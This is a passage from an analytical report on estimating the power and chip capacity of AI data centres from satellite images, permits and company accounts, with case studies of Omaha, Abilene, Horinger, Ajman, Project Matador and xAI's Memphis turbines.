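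All of this evidence comes from data centres whose owners were not trying to hide them. Concealment, or spreading chips over several smaller sites, would lower the odds of detection further, and none of these studies measures by how much. Baker and colleagues expect images to be most useful for finding hidden data centres when inspectors can visit suspicious sites.

### A test that could settle the question

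The disagreement over whether outsiders can find undeclared sites persists partly because none of these researchers has tested it directly. A government could do so with a blind search. It would pick a region where it already has a complete list of data centres, from electricity connections or tax records, and keep the list secret. It would then give a team of analysts the images, a fixed budget and a deadline, but no news reports, permits or company names. The region would need plenty of warehouses and factories, and preferably a cryptocurrency mine.

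Comparing the team's findings with the secret list would give precision and recall for an actual search. The organisers should report recall by site size, because Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic than the Federation of American Scientists about how small a site satellites can detect. A second round, in which the analysts could also use permits and press reports, would show how much of Epoch AI's success comes from such documents rather than from imagery.

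A cheaper version of the test could mix images of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database with thousands of images of other places. If analysts found 90 of the 99, the share of similar sites they could find would probably be between about 84% and 95%. But those sites are in the database mostly because someone had already written about them, so they may be easier to spot than sites the database is missing. A government's confidential list would be a fairer test, especially if it included small sites and ones that had never been in the news.

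## Can images show how much computing power a site holds?

Epoch AI usually estimates a data centre's computing capacity in two stages. It uses the cooling equipment outside a building to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw, then uses that figure to estimate how many chips the building could hold. Images provide much of the evidence for the first stage, but the second depends mostly on knowing who owns the chips and when the building opened.

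### From cooling fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity computers use turns into heat, and the cooling system has to remove that heat as fast as they produce it. The size of a site's cooling system is therefore a clue to how much power the site uses. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Denain of Epoch AI explains that the team looks at cooling first because it often has little other information about a site's power.

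The analyst first identifies the type of cooling. AI data centres commonly use cooling towers or air-cooled chillers. A cooling tower cools warm water by letting some of it evaporate. An air-cooled chiller draws outside air over coils of refrigerant and evaporates no water. From above, towers usually look like rectangular blocks with a few very large fans, and chillers like smaller boxes with many small ones. Each chiller at Stargate Abilene has 24 fans.

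The analyst then counts the units and records features such as each unit's floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. To estimate cooling capacity from these measurements, Epoch AI gathered the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and used regression, a statistical method for finding the formula that best fits known examples. The formula for air-cooled chillers predicts capacity from the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate formula.

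Two more calculations give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights, which the cooling system removes along with heat from the computers. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so the overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE. Suppose a site has 60 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, for a total of 120 megawatts. If the cooling overhead is 1.2, the computers could draw 100 megawatts, and with a peak PUE of 1.4 the whole site could draw 140 megawatts.

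Epoch AI based its default peak PUEs of 1.2 and 1.4 partly on ordinary PUEs, which measure average energy use over time. These included the Uptime Institute's average of 1.44 for data centres of at least 30 megawatts and Google's 2025 average of 1.09 across its data centres. Epoch AI expects peak values to be slightly higher than averages because cooling takes more power on hot days. Using 1.4 instead of 1.2 raises total facility power by 17%, which matters most when an analyst compares an estimate with a grid connection or permit that covers the whole site.

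### Checking the method in Omaha

The 14 large fans on one building at Google's Omaha site belong to seven cooling towers. Epoch AI's model uses the number and size of the fans to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. Epoch AI could compare this estimate with the capacity listed in a permit document, 144,480 gallons of water a minute.

The conversion relies on an industry rule that every 3 gallons a minute provide one "cooling tower ton", a unit equal to 4,396 watts:

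144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The estimate from the photograph differs from the permit-based figure by less than 1%. But the permit gives only a flow of water, and the industry rule used to convert that flow to heat assumes that water leaves the tower about 5.6°C cooler than it entered. If the real drop were 4°C, the same flow would carry away only about 152 megawatts. The comparison therefore shows that the model agrees with standard engineering practice, but it doesn't show how much heat the towers remove on a given day.

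The comparison also covers only the first step of the method. Epoch AI's default peak PUE for Google implies a cooling overhead of at most 1.2, so 210.5 megawatts of cooling should support at least 175 megawatts of IT power. Yet Epoch AI lists each building in Omaha at 79 megawatts and does not explain the difference in its summary of the site. Google may have installed spare towers, or the building may also contain computers that do no AI work, which Epoch AI leaves out of its estimates of computing capacity. Either way, the close match with the permit does little to show whether 79 megawatts is right.

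### How wrong the power estimates can be

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's actual cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on the conditions under which the unit runs. The Federation of American Scientists says that an analyst cannot determine fan speed, for example, from an image. Epoch AI therefore has to assume typical values.

Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost perfect. In other cases it had a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of that value.

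This range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges that it tuned the model partly to the reference data and that the largest error was higher at first. A model tuned to one group of sites will usually do worse on new ones. Sites not used in the tuning would provide a fairer test.

Epoch AI also gives a more cautious figure, based on additional analysis. It expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, the actual value would usually be between about 71 and 140 megawatts. One estimate in five would be further off, and the 1.4 figure doesn't limit how far.

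Unrelated errors at single sites matter less when someone adds up the capacity of a whole country, because the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Errors with a common cause do not cancel. If the formula for air-cooled chillers gave results 20% too high, a national total for sites with those chillers would also be 20% too high, however many sites it included.

### Misread and missing equipment

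An analyst who mistakes one type of cooling for another can be much further off. Epoch AI applied its formula for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts. This was unrealistic for a building of that size. By Epoch AI's figures, all eight buildings at Stargate Abilene together need only about 1.2 gigawatts. The researchers later learned that the equipment at Fairwater was a set of air-cooled condensers. Evaporative towers release far more heat per fan, so the wrong formula greatly inflated the result.

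The Fairwater figure was so extreme that Epoch AI could tell it was wrong. The same mistake at a building with fewer fans might have produced a believable figure that was twice the true one.

Some sites, such as xAI's Colossus, have both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. An analyst has to tell them apart before counting either, because each type needs its own formula. This may be one reason why the estimates for Colossus were so far apart.

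Other sites have little equipment that the model can use. For this reason, it doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, and their power has to be estimated from other evidence. New designs could also be hard to estimate. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes Galaxy, a site in Inner Mongolia where liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop and there is no central chiller plant. The site still has to release its heat outdoors, but a formula based on conventional chillers may not suit the equipment that does this.

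### Comparing several estimates of one site

Epoch AI therefore looks for other ways to estimate a site's power. One is to add up the rated output of its backup generators, as listed in an air-quality permit. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site at its peak, but some install far fewer. Epoch AI says this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centres, so this method could greatly underestimate their power.

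The size of a site's substations can also indicate how much power it receives. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite image of the area around Colossus and marked on it an existing 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. The Federation of American Scientists saw a third substation in a later image, about as large as the 150-megawatt one, and inferred that it had about the same capacity. This matched the utility's announcement that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and would get another 150 in autumn 2025. But the utility made that announcement in May, and the image dates from October, so the Federation could already have known the figure. The method also needs a similar substation of known capacity for comparison, and it misses any power that gas turbines generate on the site.

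The most reliable method, according to Epoch AI, starts with a known number of chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes a share of the processors, memory and networking in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers. Owners rarely publish the number of chips at a site, so Epoch AI mostly uses this calculation to check its cooling estimates.

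Stargate Abilene is unusually well documented. Epoch AI has six estimates of total facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that is 105 megawatts of IT power per building. This agrees with Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), which put the site at 421 megawatts in March 2026, when four of its eight buildings were running.

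Epoch AI now puts the site's IT power at 824 megawatts with all eight running, and Tom's Hardware gives about 820. The developer, Crusoe, planned a campus of 1.2 gigawatts in total, which is also close to eight times 147 megawatts. These figures may not be independent, though, because Crusoe published the site's power capacity and number of chips in a 2024 report, and anyone estimating Abilene's capacity since then could have started from those numbers. Several of the six estimates might not exist for a site whose builder had published nothing.

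There is less evidence about Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, but the estimates agree about as closely as those for Abilene. According to *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, Epoch AI estimated a capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings with dense cooling. It compared this with estimates of 304 megawatts based on the substation and 230 based on the backup generators. The highest estimate is 1.32 times the lowest, compared with 1.37 for the six Abilene estimates. So independent researchers can also get a rough power figure for a large Chinese site, at least one that its owner has announced.

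### From megawatts to chips

If the chips are unknown, Epoch AI infers their type from the site's owner and the date. It estimates which companies have bought which chips and when, and assumes a three-month delay before the chips enter use. For example, it would assume that a Google data centre that began operating in early 2026 has a mix of two generations of Google's own TPUs, and that a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025 has Nvidia's B200.

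The likely number of chips then follows from the power:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rating on the product's specification sheet. The server overhead allows for everything else in the server. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses 1.74 for the two overheads combined. At that figure, a building with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold about 57,500 chips rated at 1,000 watts. If each chip were twice as fast as an H100, the building's capacity would be about 115,000 H100e.

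A company's statement about its chips can make an estimate much less uncertain, but the wording may be ambiguous. Nvidia sells a "superchip" called the GB200 that contains two B200 processors, and calls its standard rack of 72 B200s the GB200 NVL72. Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually use "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" to mean 50,000 B200s. An analyst who took the phrase to mean 50,000 superchips would count twice as many processors.

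Epoch AI's estimates of who owns which chips also depend partly on its study of data centres. Its figures for xAI's chips come from its analysis of xAI's sites, and its study of Amazon's sites influences its figures for Amazon. Using those figures to work out what the same sites contain would be circular. Epoch AI says it avoids this by using only ownership data that comes from other sources.

An image of a roof also can't show how many of the racks inside contain chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the capacity of the buildings at Horinger by a reported occupancy rate of about 76%. That rate is for the Horinger New Area, the wider district around the campus, so the rate at Huawei's buildings could be higher or lower. If every rack were full, the current estimate of 81,000 H100e would rise to about 107,000.

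### The same power can support very different amounts of computing

Dividing a site's estimated computing capacity by its IT power shows how much the estimate depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another site in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* covers one under construction 20 kilometres from Abilene. The table compares these two sites with Horinger, Omaha and Abilene, for which Epoch AI assumes two recent models of Nvidia chip.

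| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW | Chips that Epoch AI assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 476 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 557 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 840 | Four types of Google TPU |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Stargate Shackelford (planned) | 1,400 | 3,623,000 | 2,588 | Nvidia R200 and R300 |

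Omaha has 1.4 times the IT power of Horinger but nearly 2.5 times the computing capacity. An analyst who knew only Horinger's power and applied Omaha's ratio of computing capacity to power would estimate Horinger's capacity at about 143,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

Horinger's figure is low mainly because of its Ascend chips. Xataka reports that Epoch AI estimates the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, and that a 910C has about 76% of the performance of an H100. The 910Cs would then account for about 80,000 of the 81,000 H100e. Xataka also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which considers Nvidia's latest chips about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. That is roughly consistent with Abilene's ratio, which is 2.6 times Horinger's.

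The order of the largest sites also depends on whether they are ranked by power or computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, and Elon Musk's Colossus 2 second, with 946 megawatts, or 9% less. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 36% more computing capacity, at 1,112,000 H100e compared with 818,000 for New Carlisle.

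Even on one campus, buildings with the same power capacity can have very different estimates of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that each of the three buildings operating at Google's Omaha campus has 79 megawatts of IT power. It estimates that the first, which opened in April 2024, holds the equivalent of 40,000 H100 chips, and that the third, which opened around June 2026, holds the equivalent of 111,000. The estimates differ because of the chips Epoch AI expects Google to have had at each date. Nobody outside Google has confirmed which chips are in either building, and Google could have put older ones in the new building.

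This kind of inference is weakest where the owner is unknown. Epoch AI says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns the chips at Bayin Ulanqab. If the site contained the same Nvidia chips as Abilene, its 221 megawatts would support about 273,000 H100e, more than twice the published estimate. Estimates for Chinese sites are therefore uncertain partly because it is unclear who has obtained which chips. Trade and company records may help to answer that.

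### How far this answers the sceptics

Epoch AI's results weaken the part of Heim and Pilz's objection that concerns power. If cooling equipment is visible and the analyst identifies it correctly, an image can support a useful estimate of how much power the computers could draw. The estimate doesn't establish how much they actually draw, which is also part of Heim and Pilz's objection.

The objection about chip type is still valid. Epoch AI answers it with an informed guess based on sales data and dates. That guess may be good for a company such as Google that mostly uses its own chips, but it is much less reliable when the site's owner is unknown, or has several generations of chips and could put any of them in the building.

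An estimate of the number of chips is uncertain because it depends on estimates of the power and the chip type, and on an assumption about how full the racks are. There is some indirect evidence that the method can work when the chip type is known. Some of the reference values Epoch AI used to check the cooling model came from chip counts, and the model gave roughly the power those chips would need. Working backwards from the cooling would therefore have given roughly the right number of chips at those sites.

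If an analyst estimates that a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and knows its chips are like Abilene's, the factor of 1.4 implies a range of about 88,000 to 173,000 H100e. If the chips could be anything from Horinger's to Abilene's, the range widens to between 34,000 and 173,000. That is from about a third to nearly twice the capacity used to train Grok 4.

These errors affect which false declarations an image could expose. If an owner declared 100 megawatts of IT power for a site that really has 200, Epoch AI's method would give an estimate between 143 and 280 megawatts in about 80% of cases, which is high enough to cast doubt on the declaration. But the owner could declare the correct power and claim to use older chips. Claiming that Omaha's third building has the same chips as its first would understate the third building's computing capacity by almost two-thirds, and the declared power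 would still match the cooling towers.

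## Can images test what a company says about a site?

Companies announce when they have started a data centre, finished its frame or switched it on, and a well-timed image can show that they are wrong. These statements are easier to test than a declared number of chips, because the analyst only has to see a wall, a roof or a turbine. But a statement can only be tested if it has a clear meaning and a date, and company announcements are often vague about both.

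### "Steel structures" at Ajman

In October 2024, the data centre builder Khazna announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each. EtihadWE, the utility that would supply most of the electricity, said that Khazna had broken ground and was on track to finish in 15 months, and that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Fifteen months after the announcement is January 2026, so the two dates are consistent only if work had begun by about June 2024 or some halls were to open before the rest.

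Khazna's claim about breaking ground was accurate. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's announcements with images and found that a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement already showed the outline of the site and a dark line across the soil. A sharper image from November showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

On 21 April 2025, Khazna made the more specific claim that the steel structures were "now complete". Mid-East.Info reproduced the press release, and MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* reported the same claim. But an image from 3 April shows bare ground where part of the hall's foundations should have been, so the federation concluded that Khazna could not have finished the steel by 21 April.

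That image was taken 18 days before the press release, and a large crew might have put up some steel in that time. Images from 28 May and 10 June are better evidence because they were taken after the claim. They show pale material, probably concrete slabs, over a dark foundation layer. The first image to show nearly complete thin metal supports on top of the foundations is from 22 August, and even then the eastern end of the building was still bare.

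Whether Khazna's claim was false depends on what it meant by "steel structures". The federation thinks the claim was probably optimistic or timed to make the project look further ahead, but accepts that the company may have meant something other than those metal supports. In the press release, the phrase comes just before a reference to the project's initial phase, so Khazna may have been describing only part of the building. It could even have meant steel that had been made but not yet put up. The images rule out a finished frame for the whole hall in April, but they do not show that Khazna lied.

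The opening date is easier to judge. In the April press release, Khazna gave December 2026 as the completion date for the initial phase. A Sentinel-2 image from 13 November 2025, free for anyone to view, shows the roof still under construction six weeks after the third quarter ended. The cooling equipment is installed after the roof, so the site could hardly have been running.

### A pause at Project Matador

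Fermi America raised $746 million on the stock market in October 2025 to build Project Matador, a campus near Amarillo, Texas, that it said would be the largest data centre in the world. It told investors to expect the first million square feet of space by April 2026 and 1 gigawatt of power by the end of that year. In April 2026, the company said on its website that the initial phase of construction was "already complete".

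Cleanview, a firm that sells data on energy and data centre projects, compared this statement with its monthly satellite images. In *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026), Cleanview reported that Fermi had not begun its first buildings. Workers had started clearing land in October, but the site looked essentially the same in April as in February.

To judge whether this was unusually slow, Cleanview looked at other large campuses at a similar age. Six months after construction began at Stargate Abilene, the developer had finished the shell of one building and was putting the roof on a second. Abilene's builders worked around the clock, but even a slower project would normally show some change over two months.

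In February, Fermi's chief executive, Toby Neugebauer, had already offered an explanation for the lack of activity: "We completed our first phase so fast that we paused construction temporarily." He also said the company was waiting for its final air permit. Fermi announced on 25 February that it had the permit, and described the first phase as "almost complete" in a photo caption. The images show no significant construction after that.

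If the first phase consisted only of preparing the land, Fermi's statements could be roughly true, and an image of an empty site would not refute them. The target of a million square feet by April was much more precise, and Fermi clearly missed it. Since this was a forecast, missing it is evidence of delay rather than dishonesty.

The images also couldn't show the reason for the delay, but Fermi's executives explained it. A tenant had pulled out in December. On an earnings call on 30 March, the chief financial officer said that construction would not continue until the company had a tenant and financing. In an interview for Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026), Neugebauer defended the project but agreed that it could not go ahead without a tenant. He also said that he may have misunderstood the supply of cooling equipment, and accepted this as "a failure".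 According to Axios, Fermi had disclosed in a stock market filing that it no longer expected to meet its 2026 power target.

These admissions confirm Cleanview's finding better than the press coverage does. Axios had received Cleanview's report in advance and relied partly on its images, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Fermi's executives made the admissions despite having good reason to present the project as favourably as they could.

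In May, after Neugebauer had left, Fermi said that work was "progressing on schedule", according to Bloomberg Government's *Fermi Plans to Hire New CEO and Secure Tenant Within 90 Days* (2026). That month, Bloomberg (2026) reported that the company had no tenants or revenue and that the project was largely unfinished. Both could be true if Fermi was measuring progress against a revised schedule, and an outsider would need to see the schedule Fermi was using to test its claim.

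### What permits reveal, and what companies build

Fermi had an air permit for a site with no data centre buildings. A permit shows what a company asked to do and what an authority allowed, but the company may build less, build later or never start.

Planned capacity can far exceed what developers have started building. *Bypassing the Grid*, by Cleanview's chief executive, Michael Thomas, identified 59 American data centres whose developers plan to generate their own electricity, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. By mid-2026, about 2 gigawatts of this was operating and 1.1 gigawatts was under construction. Another 32.5 gigawatts had permits but had not reached construction. Counting all permitted capacity as real would therefore have overstated the amount built or under construction more than tenfold. Much of the remaining capacity may still be built, because developers announced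 92% of the total after the start of 2025.

Permits are more useful as evidence of a site's design. Air-quality permits often list the models and capacities of the turbines a company plans to install, which Thomas found more informative than press releases. Images can then show how much of the equipment has arrived. The developer EdgeConneX plans to install 32 gas engines with a combined capacity of 126 megawatts at a site in New Albany, Ohio. Images from May 2026 showed 18 of them. If the engines are all the same size, those 18 have a capacity of about 71 megawatts, though they may not have been running yet.

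Building permits show which halls have yet to be built. Water permits can contain clues about cooling, as the one for Google's Omaha site did, and can show which companies are involved. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) concerns a plant in Memphis that would treat wastewater for reuse. The applicant is CTC Property LLC, so a search for applications by xAI could miss it. An analyst would have to recognize it by the plant's name, the Colossus Water Recycling Plant.

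A tax-abatement agreement, in which a local government reduces a company's taxes to attract investment, can indicate what a project will cost. Doña Ana County in New Mexico approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds and a 30-year property tax reduction for Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI and Oracle with a planned 2.45-gigawatt power plant. A campus of that power would cost about $65 billion at the cost per gigawatt that Epoch AI expects for Abilene. The bonds may allow for later expansion or decades of replacement equipment, so the $165 billion is a poor measure of what the companies will build first. According to Thomas, they had not begun putting up the buildings as of April 2026.

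Access to these records depends on local law. In 2025, Ohio created a 45-day approval process for power plants like these, with no public notice or hearing. Some developers in Wyoming choose existing industrial parks to avoid an 18-month state review, which would presumably have produced more documents. If a regulator decides that equipment needs no permit, as happened in Memphis, there may be no public record to compare with an image.

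### Counting turbines at Colossus

After xAI announced its Colossus data centre in Memphis in June 2024, it began installing gas turbines there to generate electricity. That August, the county health department said the turbines had no air permit, according to the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024). In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. A few months later, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local groups opposed to the turbines, commissioned aerial photographs of the site that showed 35 turbines.

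The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation because, it says, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. Local accounts contradict the claim about permits. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, the health department found no permits for the site when the centre requested them in August 2024. *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) also reported that none of the turbines had a permit until the department issued one on 2 July 2025. That permit covered 15 permanent turbines. According to the Memphis Flyer, the department said that the temporary turbines were not relevant to the application.

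xAI therefore had no permitted turbines in spring 2025, and the dispute was over whether it needed permits. Officials said that an exemption allowed the turbines to run for up to 364 days without permits. A lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center replied in June 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, that no such exemption existed for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. The centre thought xAI was relying on a rule for "nonroad engines", which the Clean Air Act does not regulate as stationary sources of pollution.

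Later decisions did not fully settle whether the earlier turbines were legal. In December 2025, the county's Air Pollution Control Board voted 6 to 1 to end an appeal against the permit, the Tri-State Defender reported. According to the law centre, the board dismissed the appeal as moot, which left that question undecided. WREG reported that an xAI spokesperson had called the appeal "baseless, politically driven". In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a revised rule in which it said it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation that had joined the appeal, took this as confirmation that the turbines had needed permits.

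The images were much less controversial than the law. The table shows how many turbines were visible in the images and how many had an air permit at the time.

| Date | Type of image | Turbines on site | Turbines with an air permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Photograph from an aircraft | 35 | 0 |
| 1 July 2025 | Satellite image | At least 24 | 0 |
| 19 October 2025 | Satellite image | 12 | 15 |

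The July count comes from *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), which the Southern Environmental Law Center published the next day, when the permit for 15 turbines was issued. The fall from 35 to 12 turbines shows that xAI removed some, but not why. The federation links the removal to public complaints, and the law centre to its own June threat to sue. Both may be right, but the company also had less need for temporary turbines once the grid was supplying 150 megawatts.

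The federation takes the October image as evidence that xAI was complying with its permit, but an image can support that only for the site it covers. In July, an xAI affiliate had bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, and in November residents began complaining about turbine noise. By January 2026, the company had 27 unpermitted turbines at Southaven to power its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulator said the turbines were exempt because they were portable, but under the EPA's new rule they appeared not to be exempt.

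An analyst who had counted only the turbines in Memphis would have missed this. The Southaven turbines would also have been hard to count from the road. According to Scientific American, a tall fence covered in black fabric surrounds the site, and little is visible above it except the tops of metal stacks.

### Signs that a building is running

A finished data centre can look much the same whether or not its computers are on, so Epoch AI relies on small signs to work out when buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus began operating. The capacity estimate for the campus depends on how many buildings are in use.

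Coloured marks on the cooling fans are one sign that a building is operating. Many satellites record different colours of light a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan appears in a slightly different position in each colour, leaving a coloured fringe that a stationary fan would not have. Epoch AI found these marks on some of Building 1's fans in an image from 11 June 2025 and treats that as the date the building became operational. The building looked structurally complete on 24 February, so it could have started more than three months earlier.

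Water vapour above cooling towers can also suggest that a building is operating. An image from 5 March 2026 shows what appears to be vapour above some of Building 1's towers but none above Building 4's, where a crane was still at work. Weather affects whether vapour is visible, but it was the same for both buildings. Epoch AI inferred that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. By 12 May, it had seen cars parked in front of Building 4 and coloured marks on some of its fans, and counted the building as operational.

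The Federation of American Scientists considers vehicles weak evidence of activity because they show only that staff are probably on site. Moving fans on cooling towers are better evidence, but contractors also run cooling systems to test them, sometimes using electric heaters in place of the computers. Moving fans on some of the towers also do not show that the whole building is in use.

Misreading these signs can greatly change an estimate of capacity. When Epoch AI counted Building 5 as operational in August 2026, partly because of coloured marks on some of the building's fans, its estimate for the campus rose from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e. If Huawei had only been testing the cooling, the true figure that day would have been about half the estimate.

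For Building 2, Epoch AI used a local government announcement instead. Huawei had made a "completion acceptance filing" around 23 September 2026, which the local government called a critical step towards operation. Epoch AI treated the filing as evidence that the structure was finished, allowed three more months for installing the servers, and estimated that the building would begin running on 22 December. That allowance fits what Epoch AI had seen at Building 5, which was almost structurally complete on 12 May and apparently running by 18 August. But the filing does not show that any chips had arrived.

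Thermal images could provide more direct evidence, and in Memphis they contradicted a public statement. After the photographs of 35 turbines appeared in April 2025, the city's mayor said only 15 were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned another flight later that month, this time with a thermal camera. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat. Some could have started after the mayor spoke, but the images make it unlikely that xAI was normally running only 15.

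Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* allows a rough comparison between thermal images and documents. The news organisation flew a drone over Southaven in late January 2026, and experts who analysed the images concluded that 15 of the 27 turbines were operating. Public records showed that at least 18 had run at some point since November. The figures are compatible because a turbine that ran in December might have been off during the flight.

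The same limitation affects claims about how often equipment runs. The Greater Memphis Chamber described the 15 permitted turbines at Colossus as a secondary emergency backup, but Floodlight's images show some of them running. Without more images or operating records, an outsider cannot tell whether xAI was using them routinely, testing them or dealing with an emergency.

These images do little to test SatVu's claim that it can detect start dates from orbit. They were taken from an aircraft and a drone, much closer to the equipment than a satellite would be, and they showed turbines, whose exhaust is far hotter than the air from a chiller. At SatVu's resolution of 3.5 metres per pixel, even one of the large fans at Google's Omaha site would be less than two pixels wide. SatVu might still see that a row of cooling units had warmed up. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful heat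 patterns to be visible at that resolution, but leaves the question to future research.

SatVu also says its monitoring works regardless of the weather, but cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light. To test the claim about start dates, SatVu could estimate when each of a group of data centres began running, and only then see the utilities' meter readings. The group should include some sites where contractors tested the cooling weeks before the servers arrived, to check whether SatVu mistakes these tests for the start of operations.

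## What do company accounts show about computing capacity?

A company's accounts cover all of its sites, including any that outsiders have never found, while a satellite image shows only one. Companies listed on an American stock exchange have to file audited accounts every year in a 10-K report, and unaudited accounts after each of the other three quarters in a 10-Q. In the summer of 2026, Microsoft, a large buyer of AI chips, filed a 10-K for the year to 30 June, and Nvidia, the leading supplier, filed a 10-Q for the quarter to 26 July.

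Both filings report dollar amounts. To estimate computing capacity, an analyst has to convert the dollars to megawatts and the megawatts to H100 equivalents (H100e), and either conversion can introduce errors.

### What a buyer reports

The table gives the most relevant figures from the accounts of Microsoft.

| Line in the accounts | Figure at June 2026 | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
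| Capex (cash paid for property and equipment) | $115.9 billion in the year | How fast the company is building | How much of it went on AI |
| Servers, network equipment and software, at cost | $215.9 billion | What the company holds and has not retired | The chips, and how many are running |
| Construction commitments | $34.6 billion | Building work under contract | Where the work will be |
| Purchase commitments | $194.1 billion | Other orders, mostly for data centres | What the orders are for |
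| Leases signed but not begun | $329.1 billion | Data centres that landlords will provide | Their size |
| Useful life of servers and network equipment | 2 to 6 years | How long the company expects to use them | When it will really retire them |

Capex, the best-known of these figures, rose by 80% from the year before. It records payments, so it leaves out equipment that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for. Unpaid purchases of property and equipment grew from $6.9 billion to $26.7 billion over the year.

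The line for servers comes closest to measuring computing capacity, and it grew by $83.0 billion in the year. Companies also report a lower, net figure for all their property after subtracting depreciation, the share of an asset's cost that they charge against profit each year. The figure at cost is a better guide to capacity, because a four-year-old server has lost most of its value in the accounts but may compute as fast as when it was new. A company that decides its servers will last six years instead of four also reports higher profits, even though its computing capacity hasn't changed.

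Many companies separately list construction in progress, which is money already spent on assets that are not ready for use. A sharp rise in this figure suggests that new capacity will open soon. Microsoft's breakdown of its property has no such line, so readers cannot tell finished data halls from half-built ones.

The commitments give an earlier sign of new capacity. Of the $194.1 billion in purchase commitments, $169.0 billion falls due by June 2027. Leases that had not yet begun totaled $92.7 billion in June 2025 and more than three times that a year later. They start between mid-2026 and mid-2033 and run for up to 20 years, although some depend on conditions that the parties have not yet met.

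None of these lines shows where the computers are. Microsoft splits its long-lived assets between the United States ($300.4 billion) and other countries ($175.2 billion), but it sorts them by the location of the subsidiary that controls them, so a data centre in one country could count towards another. The total also includes $119.7 billion of goodwill, which is what Microsoft paid for other companies above the value of their identifiable assets. Microsoft said on its July earnings call that it had added 88 data centres during the year, but this number does not measure their capacity.

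### What a supplier reports

A chip maker's revenue is a useful check on the whole market because it includes sales to private companies and government bodies that publish no accounts. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $89.0 billion from data-centre products in the quarter to July, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

Nvidia also has to disclose how much it depends on its largest customers. One customer accounted for 16% of total revenue in the quarter, or about $15.4 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that two customers, "Customer A" and "Customer B", accounted for 23% and 16% in the same quarter of 2025. A few customers therefore account for much of Nvidia's revenue, but the filings do not name them.

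Even a customer's name might not identify who uses the chips. These percentages refer to direct customers, which can be distributors or manufacturers that build servers for someone else. A customer that accounts for 16% of revenue could be a cloud company or a server maker that supplies a dozen cloud companies.

The geographical figures have the same weakness, because Nvidia sorts its revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters. Sales to customers based in Taiwan tripled in a year, to $27.0 billion. Since many of the world's server makers are Taiwanese, this probably reflects who assembles the machines more than where they run. Sales to customers based in China, including Hong Kong, were $7.9 billion. Nvidia says its licensed shipments of H200 chips to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. The rest of the $7.9 billion could include gaming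 products or equipment for sites in other countries, and only trade records could show which products entered China.

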